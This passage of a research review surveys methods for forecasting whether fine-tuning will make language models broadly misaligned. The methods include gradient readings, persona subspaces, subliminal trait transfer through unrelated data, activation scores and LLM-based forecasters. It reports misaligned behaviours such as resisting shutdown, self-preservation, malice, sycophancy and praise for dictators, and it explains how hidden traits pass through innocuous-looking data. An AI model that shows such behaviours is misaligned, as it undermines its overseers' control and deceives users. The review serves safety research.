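The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had chosen because they showed interesting behaviour, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate also changes with the judge and the scoring threshold. In its tests of eight models and 13 datasets, models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

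Many models barely show the effect. When *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* repeated the experiment on 12 open models, only two became misaligned consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Someone who always predicted that training on insecure code would not cause misalignment would therefore usually be right, so a gradient forecast is useful only if it identifies the exceptions.

### What the first training step predicts

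Nadaf tested whether the first gradient already points towards broad misalignment, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The share of misaligned answers was no use for this, because it has no simple gradient and was zero before training. Nadaf instead paired each of 195 test prompts $x_i$ with a misaligned answer $a_i^+$ and an aligned answer $a_i^-$ of similar length, and measured the margin, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

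$$M_i(\theta)=\log\frac{p_\theta(a_i^+\mid x_i)}{p_\theta(a_i^-\mid x_i)}$$

The margin rises when the misaligned answer becomes more probable relative to the aligned one. Both answers came from the same pool, written by already misaligned models. If the aligned answers had come from the original model, a change in writing style alone could have moved the margin. Before fine-tuning, the average margin was −79 nats (units of natural logarithm), so the model gave the aligned answers much higher probability.

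The forecast uses the sign-based formula for Adam's first step. For a dataset $D$, the first-step reading for prompt $i$ is

$$R_i(D)=-\nabla M_i(\theta_0)\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla L_D(\theta_0)\big)$$

A positive reading means the first step should move the margin towards the misaligned answer. Nadaf computed the training gradient from 64 examples, then fine-tuned the model on the insecure code and on the educational version, three times each. Nadaf grouped related prompts into 75 clusters, averaged the values within each cluster, and compared the readings with how far the margins had moved at six points in training.

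The correlation was between 0.77 and 0.80 throughout, so the first step explained about 60% of the variation between clusters, as much at step 375 as at step 20. The prediction was made in advance and is among the best first-order results on a model of this size.

### Which prompts move and which dataset moves them

The correlation is less useful for choosing data than it sounds, because the readings mostly identify prompts whose margins move easily under any training. Readings from one version of the code predicted movement under the other version nearly as well as under their own. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's activations on the test prompts before fine-tuning could predict detailed alignment scores afterwards.

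To compare datasets, Nadaf scaled the readings to cosine similarities. The averages were:

| Direction | Cosine with the margin gradient |
|---|---|
| First step on insecure code | 0.0194 |
| First step on the same code, educational prompts | 0.0179 |
| First step on secure code | 0.0184 |
| First step on ordinary helpful chat | 0.0235 |
| First step on insecure code with prompts and answers mismatched | 0.0317 |
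| Finished updates of three misaligned models | 0.0028 to 0.0037 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

The insecure code scored higher than its educational counterpart in 69% of clusters, a small but statistically clear difference. But ordinary chat scored higher than both, so a developer who screened datasets by this score would reject the harmless chat before the insecure code. All the text datasets raised the margin by a similar amount, and Nadaf could not explain why.

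The finished updates from models that became misaligned after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice point towards the margin less than a single step on harmless chat does. Those models learned from different data, so the comparison is weak evidence about intent. It does show that a large cosine at the start of training does not reliably indicate a dangerous fine-tune.

After training, the average margin had risen by 39.5 nats with the insecure code and 35.0 with the educational version, the order predicted from the readings. But a judge marked 1.8% to 5.2% of the models' own answers as misaligned after insecure-code training and 4.5% to 8.0% after educational training, the reverse of the original finding. Because the expected difference in behaviour never appeared, the experiment could not establish whether the small difference in gradients forecasts one. The rises in the margin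 closed only about half of the initial gap, so on average the models still preferred the aligned answers.

### Blocking a direction in the activations and in the gradient

Nadaf also looked for the internal structure that lets the effects of narrow training spread. Nadaf ran the original model on the same text twice, once after a system prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as careful. Since the text was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the writer. Repeating this with many prompts gave a small set of directions, called a persona subspace, for each of four subjects: medicine, finance, sport and code.

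The four subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, where 1 means identical and random subspaces would score 0.0008. Most of this overlap lay outside a similar subspace for writing style. The model therefore represented a reckless writer in partly the same way whatever the subject, which would allow bad advice about one subject to spread to the others.

To test this route, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice and removed the persona subspace from the activations at three layers throughout training. A separate set of runs left the activations alone and removed the subspace from the gradient. Those runs trained only the matrices that write each layer's results into the residual stream, so they have their own baseline:

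| Training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed from activations | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed from activations | 27.5% |
| Output matrices only, full gradient | 26.7% |
| Output matrices only, persona subspace removed from gradient | 26.6% |
| Output matrices only, gradient restricted to persona subspace | 11.5% |

Adding the main persona direction to the original model's activations, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, which is good evidence that the subspace can cause broad misalignment. The effect of removing the subspace is harder to interpret, because the model also stopped giving the bad financial advice it had been trained to give. The intervention may have prevented it from acting as a reckless adviser at all. The random subspace was also a weak control, since it probably carried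 much less of the model's normal activity.

The contrast between activations and gradients makes sense once the computation is written out. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $a$ by a weight matrix $W$. The part of its output along a persona direction $\hat u$ is

$$\hat u^\top W a$$

Removing the persona direction $\hat u$ from the gradient of $W$ keeps $\hat u^\top W$ fixed, but the input $a$ can still change because training also alters earlier layers. If $\hat u^\top W$ is $(1,0)$ and the input changes from $(0,1)$ to $(2,1)$, the output along $\hat u$ rises from 0 to 2, even though $\hat u^\top W$ has not changed. Removing $\hat u$ from the activations deletes this component regardless of what caused it.

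In this experiment, the model would have become just as misaligned even if none of the dataset's gradient had lain in the dangerous subspace, so a small share there does not show that a dataset is safe. A better score would follow each weight's effect through the whole network, as the first-order formula for the refusal direction does. With a persona direction in its place, that formula would include changes that begin in earlier layers, which the filtered gradient missed. Nadaf names a measurement of this kind as one of the most valuable next steps but did not carry it out, so the failed filter is evidence against only one simple use of gradients.

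### Gradients of the insecure code itself

If intent matters, the same code should produce different gradients under innocent and suspicious prompts. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, tested this in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct before any insecure-code training. Two insecure examples, or two educational ones, often produced similar gradients. An insecure example and an educational one often produced gradients that were at right angles or pointed in opposite directions, even though their answers were identical. Giordani concludes that the two datasets change the model in different and possibly opposing ways, and that insecure code erodes earlier alignment training.

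Giordani subtracted a mean before comparing the gradients. If that mean is the average over both datasets, subtracting it can make gradients "opposing" even when they originally pointed in similar directions. For example, gradients of $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their average leaves $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, whose cosine is −1. Training on either dataset would still move the model mostly in the same direction. The comparison also covered only one weight matrix near the end of the network.

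More importantly, Giordani compared the two kinds of code with each other, not with misaligned answers. Any consistent difference in the wording of the prompts could separate the gradients. To forecast misalignment, a researcher must also show that the gradients from insecure code point towards it.

Reddy and colleagues made that comparison. They collected harmful answers to non-coding questions from two models fine-tuned on insecure code, then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples by how closely their gradients matched those of the harmful answers. They repeated the calculation in the same models before insecure-code training. The AUCs for telling insecure examples from secure ones were:

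| Model used for the gradients | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

The first column, which shows the scores before fine-tuning, tests whether the method can forecast misalignment, and the results are poor. The Qwen score was barely better than chance, and the Mistral score was worse than chance. In the original Mistral model, secure code looked slightly more like the harmful answers than insecure code did. The link between insecure code and harmful answers became strong only after the model had become misaligned. Even the "before" scores depend on harmful answers written by the fine-tuned models, which a developer would not have before fine-tuning.

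Averaging a weak score over 6,000 examples can make it useful for comparing whole datasets. But averaging can't correct a score that points in the wrong direction, and for Mistral it would probably have made the wrong answer look more certain.

Further tests by Reddy and colleagues suggest that the score depends on details of the model. The fine-tuned Mistral model still separated the two kinds of code well when the harmful answers came from Qwen (AUC 0.832), but the fine-tuned Qwen model did far worse than chance with Mistral's answers (0.247). Among Qwen coding models without insecure-code training, the AUC rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion. They had successfully filtered the Tulu 3 dataset with gradients from a model without that training, but they were looking for data resembling unsafe answers in general, an easier target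 than behaviour that had yet to emerge.

Subtracting each example's similarity to aligned answers might help, since He and colleagues found that a one-sided comparison worked badly for refusal. Nadaf's margin already does this, and it detected a small difference between datasets that differed only in their prompts.

### When unrelated data provably transfers a trait

Gradients provide more than a hint of a hidden side effect in one setting, subliminal learning. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that a "student" model can pick up a trait from a "teacher" model through data that seems unrelated to the trait. For example, they gave a teacher a preference for owls and had it write strings of numbers. A student trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when teacher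 and student derive from the same model.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the shared origin matters. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate its core, which takes only a few lines if the student learns by squared error. Both models start from weights $\theta_0$, and acquiring the trait moves the teacher by a small amount $\Delta\theta_T$. Let $J$ be the matrix of slopes that gives the change in the number outputs for a small change in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta\theta_T$, and the student's first gradient step to match them is

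$$\Delta\theta_S\approx\eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta\theta_T$$

The inner product of the two movements cannot be negative:

$$\Delta\theta_T\cdot\Delta\theta_S\approx\eta\,\|J\Delta\theta_T\|^2\ge 0$$

So the student moves partly in the teacher's direction unless the teacher's change has no first-order effect on the numbers. If the teacher acquired its trait through one small gradient step, $\Delta\theta_T=-\epsilon\nabla L_{\text{trait}}$, the student's loss on the trait changes by

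$$\nabla L_{\text{trait}}\cdot\Delta\theta_S\approx-\frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\,\|J\Delta\theta_T\|^2\le 0$$

Training on numbers therefore makes the trait stronger, or at worst leaves it unchanged to first order.

Suppose a model's number output is $w_1+w_2$ and its preference for owls depends only on $w_1$. The teacher raises $w_1$ by 0.1, which raises its number output by 0.1. The student is trained only on that output and matches it by raising both weights by 0.05, so it acquires half of the teacher's change in $w_1$. In a different network, whose number output is $w_2-w_1$, training to match the same increase would lower $w_1$ and weaken the preference for owls.

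The proof covers only one small training step, so Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested a full training run in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The teacher model learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student model saw only random noise and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs, which had no assigned meaning. It still recognised digits with 55% accuracy on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

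The cosine between the gradients for matching the teacher and for recognising digits averaged only 0.0075, but it was positive on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned part at each step, digit accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. A very small alignment can evidently produce a large side effect if it persists, so a cosine near zero is not enough to rule one out.

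*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result from the empirical neural tangent kernel. If $M$ is the kernel between the digit outputs on a real image and the extra outputs on noise, one idealised step changes the digit outputs in proportion to $-MM^\top\nabla\ell$, where $\ell$ is the teacher's digit loss. Because $MM^\top$ is positive semidefinite, this step cannot increase $\ell$ to first order. The rank of $MM^\top$ is at most the number of extra outputs, so a student that matches only a few of them may learn less. Over many steps the kernels change, and the guarantee no longer holds.

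Zhang and Chen turned the same idea into a forecast. They taught a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then trained a student to match only the teacher's outputs for handwritten digits. Before training the student, a researcher can estimate how much of the harmful change is recoverable from the digit outputs:

$$\chi=\frac{g\cdot\Delta\theta_{\text{visible}}}{g\cdot\Delta\theta_T}$$

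Here $g$ is the gradient of the confusion and $\Delta\theta_{\text{visible}}$ is the part of the teacher's change that the digit outputs reveal to first order. In a small fully connected network, $\chi$ was about 0.45 and the student reproduced 41% of the teacher's confusion. In a convolutional network, both were close to zero. The close match in the fully connected network may be partly luck, because $\chi$ was only 0.11 when calculated from 16 images instead of 5,000, and results varied a lot between runs.

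The theorem applies less neatly to language models. It assumes plain gradient descent, and Adam can break its guarantee. Suppose the number output has slopes of 1 and 0.1 with respect to two weights, and the teacher's weights move by 0.1 and −0.2. The output rises by 0.08, so Adam's first step raises both of the student's weights by the same amount. The student's step then has a negative inner product with the teacher's, because the teacher's second weight fell by more than its first rose.

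*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) nevertheless found the effect in language models under exactly these conditions. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it appeared with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning. It also needed an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, and did not appear with plain gradient descent even when the training loss was about as low. The theorem guarantees the direction of the effect but not a noticeable size, so these results are consistent with it. However, they show that it is a poor guide to when a developer will see subliminal learning in practice.

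### Misbehaviour that appears late

A first-step forecast works best if side effects build up alongside the task. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that they often don't when models are trained on insecure code. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 but showed no statistically significant misalignment until later. In the linear picture, side effects should grow more slowly as the model masters the task, because its errors on the training examples shrink. Misalignment that starts after the task is nearly learned suggests that the kernel linking code to other questions has changed.

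A slow, steady drift could also explain the late onset, since the study defined onset as the point where misalignment became statistically significant, and such a drift would take time to get there. Nadaf's margins fit this explanation, as the average had risen by 37.4 nats at step 20 of 375, out of an eventual 39.5. A model's preferences can shift early while its written answers remain acceptable. However, the shift was almost as large with the educational code, so it was not an early sign of misalignment specifically.

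*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also reports cases where misalignment began early. Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models misaligned, on average after 38.6% of task progress. Much of this misalignment may not be a spread to unrelated behaviour, because the test questions about safety and harm overlap with the content of bad medical advice. But in one base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, truthfulness had begun to fall by step 3, when the model had learned about 6% of the insecure-code task. A short trial run would have caught that case but missed many of the others.

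Two further results limit any forecast that uses only the starting gradient. Three open models became misaligned with one random seed but not with another, although the starting weights and data were the same. When the researchers trained GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate, it kept 97.7% of its task performance but lost 76.5% of the misalignment. The dataset's gradient at the starting weights is identical at both learning rates. A forecast of whether misalignment will appear therefore has to account for the length and speed of training as well as the data.

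### The same data with different starting weights

The outcome can also depend on small differences in the model's pretraining. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a series of OLMo3 pretraining checkpoints on insecure code and measured how much probability each one gave to misaligned answers to general questions. Some checkpoints became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly during pretraining.

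Their other tests show how quickly a model's way of generalising can change. On one set of arithmetic problems designed to lead the model into copying a pattern, OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its pretraining loss and scores on common benchmarks stayed stable. Two checkpoints that look equivalent on standard tests may therefore respond to the same fine-tuning data in opposite ways.

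This makes it risky to reuse a forecast after updating a model, even if the update seems minor. It also casts doubt on scoring data with one model and training another, at least for emergent misalignment. Gradient forecasts could still work, because the gradients may change sign along with the outcome. Wen and colleagues found that one further step of pretraining barely changed the model's behaviour on their prompting tests, so the behaviour is at least stable around each checkpoint. They did not compare the insecure-code gradient with a misalignment gradient at each checkpoint. That comparison would test whether the first-step reading can predict the direction of the spread. Because some checkpoints became safer, a score that always predicted a rise in misalignment would be much less likely to succeed.

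## Forecasts that do not use gradients

Gradients take a lot of computation, and those measured before training can predict a change in the wrong direction, as they did for insecure code in Mistral. They are worth computing only if they forecast side effects better than simpler methods do. Some of these methods use the model's activations or the text of the dataset, and others extrapolate from how models have behaved after similar training.

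### Scoring examples by the model's activations

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations associated with a trait, such as malice or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, along with a score called the projection difference. Let $y$ be the training answer to prompt $x$, $y'$ the answer the model would give now, $a$ the activation at a chosen layer and $v$ the persona vector. The score is

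$$\text{score}(x,y)=v\cdot\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

A positive score means that the training answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer, so training on it should strengthen the trait. A simpler version, the vector filter, omits the projection of the model's own answer, so the model doesn't have to generate an answer to every prompt. But it can give a high score to a training answer even when the model already shows the trait about as strongly. For example, one training answer may have a projection of 3 where the model's own answer has 2.8, and another may have 1 where the model's own has −1. The vector filter ranks the first higher, although training on the second would change the model more.

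Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, show how these scores relate to influence functions. They replace the usual query, the loss on a fixed answer, with the activation along the persona vector, $f_v(x)=v\cdot a(x)$. If we ignore curvature, one small training step on an example $z$ changes this activation on a test prompt $x$ by

$$\Delta f_v(x)\approx-\eta\,\nabla_\theta f_v(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z)=-\eta\,v^\top J_x J_z^\top\,\nabla_a L(z)$$

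$J_x$ and $J_z$ contain the derivatives of the activations with respect to the weights, on the test prompt and the training example respectively. Their product is a kernel like the one in Ren and Sutherland's decomposition, but for activations instead of logits. Replacing the kernel with the identity matrix leaves $-\eta\,v\cdot\nabla_a L(z)$, which no longer depends on the test prompt. Kowal and colleagues then replace $-\nabla_a L(z)$, the direction to move the activation to lower the loss, with the difference between the activations for the training answer and for the model's own answer. The result is the projection difference.

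They call this a first-order approximation, but that overstates its accuracy, because using the identity matrix assumes that every example carries over equally well to every prompt. The second replacement is plausible, but the derivation puts no limit on its error.

### How the activation scores compare with influence functions

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with four datasets, each half harmless and half flawed. The flawed halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong answers to maths problems. The team ranked all the examples with each method, removed those at one end of the ranking, retrained the model and had a judge score its answers for malice or sycophancy. The methods differed greatly in speed:

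| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples | Source of the query |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | Persona vector |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | Persona vector |
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds | Fine-tuned model's own answers |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | Persona vector and fine-tuned model's own answers |

The times for the last two methods leave out the computation of the inverse Hessian, so the true gap is larger.

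For malice in Qwen, Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. The two low-compute scores beat ordinary influence functions when the training topic was close to the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. They did worse on the flawed maths answers, where the vector filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all. We would expect dropping the kernel to cause trouble here, because the question is whether an error in arithmetic carries over to a conversation about something else. For sycophancy in Qwen, though, the projection difference was the best method on opinions and medical advice, and in Llama the influence functions did worse than the methods that used persona vectors.

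The comparison gave the two gradient methods information a developer would not have before training: their queries came from the fine-tuned model's most malicious or sycophantic answers. The two activation-based scores need only the starting model, so their competitive results are more impressive as forecasts than the ranking suggests. The comparison also leaves open how well Concept Influence would do with queries from the starting model.

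Kowal and colleagues also tested the methods on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training a base model on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score of 67, with a malice score of 0.8. The vector filter was the best method in this test, but even training on all the conversations raised malice by less than two points.

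### Forecasting which prompts will change

Activations can also help predict where misbehaviour will appear. Before narrow fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues recorded the activations of two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on test questions. They measured how strongly each question's activation pointed along 150 random directions, then fitted a linear regression to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers to that question would be. On questions left out of the fit, the regression explained 20% to 50% of the variation in harmlessness. Activations from the original pretrained model worked as well as those from the chat model.

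The regression has to be fitted to scores from a model that has already gone through the fine-tuning, so it can extend a partial safety test to more questions but can't predict how a new dataset will change a model.

A second measurement by the same team comes closer to an advance forecast. They took the main directions of the training prompts' activations and calculated how much of each test prompt's activation lay within them. Test prompts with more of this overlap shifted during fine-tuning in directions more like those of the training prompts. At the middle layer, a curve fitted to the overlap explained 84% of the variation in that similarity, compared with 3% for random directions. At the last layer, it explained only 26%. The overlap is a crude substitute for the kernel. It predicts that two prompts will move together, but not whether they will move towards harm, which depends on the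 training answers.

### Asking a language model to read the data

A developer could also give the dataset to a capable language model and ask what training on it would do. Chen and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Forecasting* with more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. Ten of the datasets contained deliberate flaws, six were harmless, and 16 came from ordinary training collections, most with some flawed examples mixed in. They measured each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option. The final test used only datasets that the forecasters had not seen and the five most capable models.

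Seventeen leading language models did poorly when simply asked for a probability. Their AUCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Models asked to forecast their own behaviour scored 0.448.

The team did much better by breaking up the problem. One model, GPT-5, searched the dataset and wrote a report on its flaws. A reader then scored how coherently those flaws pushed towards each kind of failure. A logistic regression combined four numbers:

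$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=w_0+w_1\alpha+w_2\gamma+w_3B+w_4b$$

Here $p$ is the forecast probability that the failure will increase. The base rate $\alpha$ is how often this failure increased in earlier fine-tunes, and $\gamma$ is the reader's score for this failure. $B$ is the reader's highest score for any failure, and $b$ is how often the model already chose the misaligned option. The weights $w$ come from earlier fine-tunes of 12 weaker models.

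This forecaster reached an AUC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Always forecasting 22%, the share of positive cases, would score about 0.17. When GPT-5.6 Sol combined the same four numbers itself, it ranked the cases almost as well (AUC 0.785), but its probabilities were less accurate than the constant forecast (Brier score 0.206).

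The regression relied almost entirely on $B$, which measures how strongly the dataset pushes towards its worst failure, whichever one that is. The forecaster therefore mostly recognises datasets that are bad in general. That may be enough to decide whether to train, but it may help less in deciding what to test afterwards.

Its usefulness for cleaning data is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues had a classifier use the forecasts to remove examples from UltraChat, a public set of conversations. On the multiple-choice questions, misalignment rose least with this filter in all four models they tried, with a tie in one. But the results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of random examples. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, misalignment rose by 0.09 with the filter and 0.13 without it, a difference within the margin of error.

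### Datasets whose effects are hard to see

Reading a dataset reveals a danger only if the text gives some sign of it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes 6,575 datasets, collected with automated searches, in which the signs are weak. Each has about 150 examples, and training a small Qwen model on it raises the rate of one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. Many of the datasets look like ordinary training data. One consists of everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

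Ye and colleagues searched for datasets that would cause a target behaviour that language models would fail to predict. Three versions of GPT-5.6 read each dataset and predicted which behaviour from a list it would cause. All three missed the target behaviour for 20% of the datasets. Because the search selected for such failures, that figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary data hides a side effect, but it shows that a dataset can have a side effect even when none of these models predicts it.

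In a smaller test with 64 of the datasets, 21 machine-learning researchers tried to name a behaviour that each dataset caused, and they were right in 63% of 168 attempts. Most datasets caused several of the eight behaviours, so random guessing would have scored 50%. The best language model scored 86%, but it picked the intended behaviour only 57% of the time. Most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which 67% of these datasets happened to cause, so always giving that answer would have scored higher than the researchers did.

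When the team trained five other Qwen and Llama models on the data, 72% of the datasets raised the target behaviour in all five, so the side effects are not just quirks of one small model. The share was 84% for datasets that all the automated readers had understood and 53% for those that none had. The effects of the datasets that are hardest to read therefore tend to depend more on the model, and a method that looks inside the model might have an advantage there. But some effects failed to appear even when the team retrained the same model, and no method could reliably forecast those.

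### From behaviour in one domain to behaviour in another

A developer who fine-tunes a model on medical advice will probably test it on medical questions, but may not think to test it on home repairs. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that the rate of bad answers in the training domain can predict the rate elsewhere. The relationship is close to a straight line after both rates go through a probit transform:

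$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into about 2. The slope $\beta$ says how quickly the trait spreads as the model learns it. With an invented intercept $\alpha$ of −0.5, two slopes give these forecasts:

| Unsafe answers in the training domain | Forecast elsewhere, slope 0.6 | Forecast elsewhere, slope 0.4 |
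|---|---|---|
| 16% | 14% | 18% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 54% | 46% |
| 98% | 77% | 63% |

The team trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and on sycophantic advice about law or medicine. They varied the learning rate over six orders of magnitude and, in the largest model, also varied the length of training, the amount of data and other settings. For each pair of domains, the results from all five models fell close to a single line. Changing the settings mostly moved a model along that line, so training that reduced the spread of a trait usually did so by teaching the trait less well.

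To test how well the line forecasts, they fitted it to four models and used it to predict the fifth. They scored the predictions with $R^2$, where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the fifth model's average, and a negative value is worse than that. The median $R^2$ was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy, but the typical error was around 10 percentage points for both traits. Seven of the 50 tests on unsafe advice had a negative $R^2$. The worst was −6.81, for OLMo-3-7B trained on sports and tested on cooking, where there was little variation to explain.

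The forecast requires the rate of bad answers in the training domain, which a developer can measure only after fine-tuning, so it replaces some of the testing but none of the training. The domains are also fairly close, since medicine, cooking and home repairs all involve giving practical advice. The line has not been tested here on domains as far apart as those in Betley and colleagues' work, where training on insecure code led to praise for dictators.

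The rates also depend heavily on the judge. When Mukherjee and colleagues rescored 547,156 answers with Betley's stricter definition of misalignment, the share they counted as unsafe fell from 25.4% to 4.3%. The relationship for medicine and home repairs stayed roughly linear, so that relationship may be more dependable than any particular rate.

### Changing how far a trait spreads

The choice of layers changed the slope more than the other settings did. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers at a time. For medical advice and home repairs, training the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63, and training the last three gave 0.37. The last layers gave a lower slope in all ten pairs of domains for unsafe advice. In Qwen2.5-14B, training only the last layers typically gave a slope 0.28 below that of training every layer, while changing the LoRA rank or the penalty on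 large weights shifted the slope by at most 0.13. Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers they trained.

The first row of the table above shows that a lower slope does not always mean less harm, so the team compared runs with nearly equal rates of unsafe answers in the training domain. Across 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers instead of the first lowered the rate of unsafe answers in other domains by a median of 2 points. But when at least half of the answers in the training domain were unsafe, the median reduction was 28 points.

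Researchers can test gradient methods against this pattern, because the first-step forecast is a sum over layers and each layer's share can be calculated before training. If the forecast captures how traits spread, the early layers should contribute more to bad advice in other domains, relative to their effect in the training domain. A steering experiment suggests that activations alone won't explain the pattern. Adding an unsafe direction to Qwen2.5-14B's activations had the strongest effect in the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth.

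### Borrowing results from other models and from prompts

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, compared a wider range of simple forecasts. They fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of one trait at a time, such as cooperation or power-seeking, and measured the change in 23 others. They then ranked the side effects by size and direction and checked how well each forecast matched the ranking:

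| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with the side effects |
|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| System prompt telling the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Average side effect of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, from the definitions of the traits | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning the same model on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
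| The model's prediction about itself | 0.24 |

A system prompt is the easiest of these methods to use because it requires no training. A developer can tell the model to be highly cooperative, test its other traits, and get a fair idea of how training for cooperation would change them. However, the forecast is specific to the type of training, because side effects from reinforcement learning had a correlation of only 0.42 with those from supervised fine-tuning.

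The forecast in the third row ignores the trait that the developer wants to train and assumes that the model will change as it usually does. In Qwen3.5-9B, this usual drift pointed towards the base model, with a correlation of 0.88 across the 24 traits. Ji and colleagues' theory of elasticity would predict such a return. Nadaf's first-step readings also mostly identified prompts that move easily under any training. A gradient forecast, like any other method, should therefore have to beat the model's average drift before anyone concludes that it predicts the effects of a particular dataset.

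Some side effects would be hard to guess from the trait's name. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, by an average of 0.84 standard deviations. Training a model to claim that it is sentient raised its tendency towards self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations. Hunter and colleagues ran each fine-tune only once. The example answers for one trait also often contained hints of others, so part of the measured spread may come from the text rather than from how the models generalise.

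### Short trial runs

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2026) proves that no amount of testing a model's outputs can guarantee how the model will behave after an update. A short trial run does not rely on outputs alone, because it updates the weights and records the result.

*TuneAhead* combines gradient measurements with simpler information to forecast a fine-tuned model's score. Luo and colleagues describe each planned run by 24 numbers. Fourteen come from the dataset, such as its size and its share of near-duplicates. The other ten come from 100 trial training steps and include how fast the loss falls, the average size of the gradient, and how consistently gradients point the same way from one step to the next. A set of decision trees learns from past runs how these numbers relate to the final score. Including the measurements from the trial steps greatly improved forecasts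 of a general knowledge score.

The typical error on 370 new runs was 1.47 percentage points, compared with 2.11 for the best competing method, which uses the scores of smaller models. The results give little evidence that the gradients account for this accuracy. Forecasts from all ten trial-run measurements, without the dataset features, had an error of 3.38 points, while forecasts from the early fall in the loss alone had an error of 3.33. The most influential features were the stability of the loss and its flatness around the current weights.

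Luo and colleagues built the *TuneAhead* predictor from more than 1,300 complete fine-tunes of a single model. With about 400 fine-tunes of Llama-3-8B, the typical error was 5.02 points. The method therefore suits a company that fine-tunes the same model repeatedly. Using it to cancel runs likely to score below 55% would have saved 58% of the computation and kept 94.5% of the successful runs. Losing one good run in 18 is reasonable for that saving, but a safety screen that missed one dangerous run in 18 would be harder to accept. Nobody has yet trained *TuneAhead* to predict refusal or misalignment.

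### When each forecast is available

The methods answer different questions at different times, so a single ranking by accuracy would mean little:

| Method | Earliest use | What it forecasts | Gradient method on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection difference and vector filter | Before training | Which examples strengthen a trait | Yes, but with queries from the fine-tuned model |
| Regression on prompt activations | After scoring some of the fine-tuned model's answers | Which other prompts will get harmful answers | None |
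| Language model with a trained combiner | Before training, given results from earlier fine-tunes | Whether a named failure will increase | None |
| System prompt | Before training | Which other traits will rise or fall | None |
| Same fine-tuning on another model | Before training the target model | Which other traits will rise or fall | None |
| Probit line | After training and testing in one domain | The rate of a trait in another domain | None |
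| *TuneAhead* | After 100 steps | Score on a task | Includes gradient features but does not isolate them |

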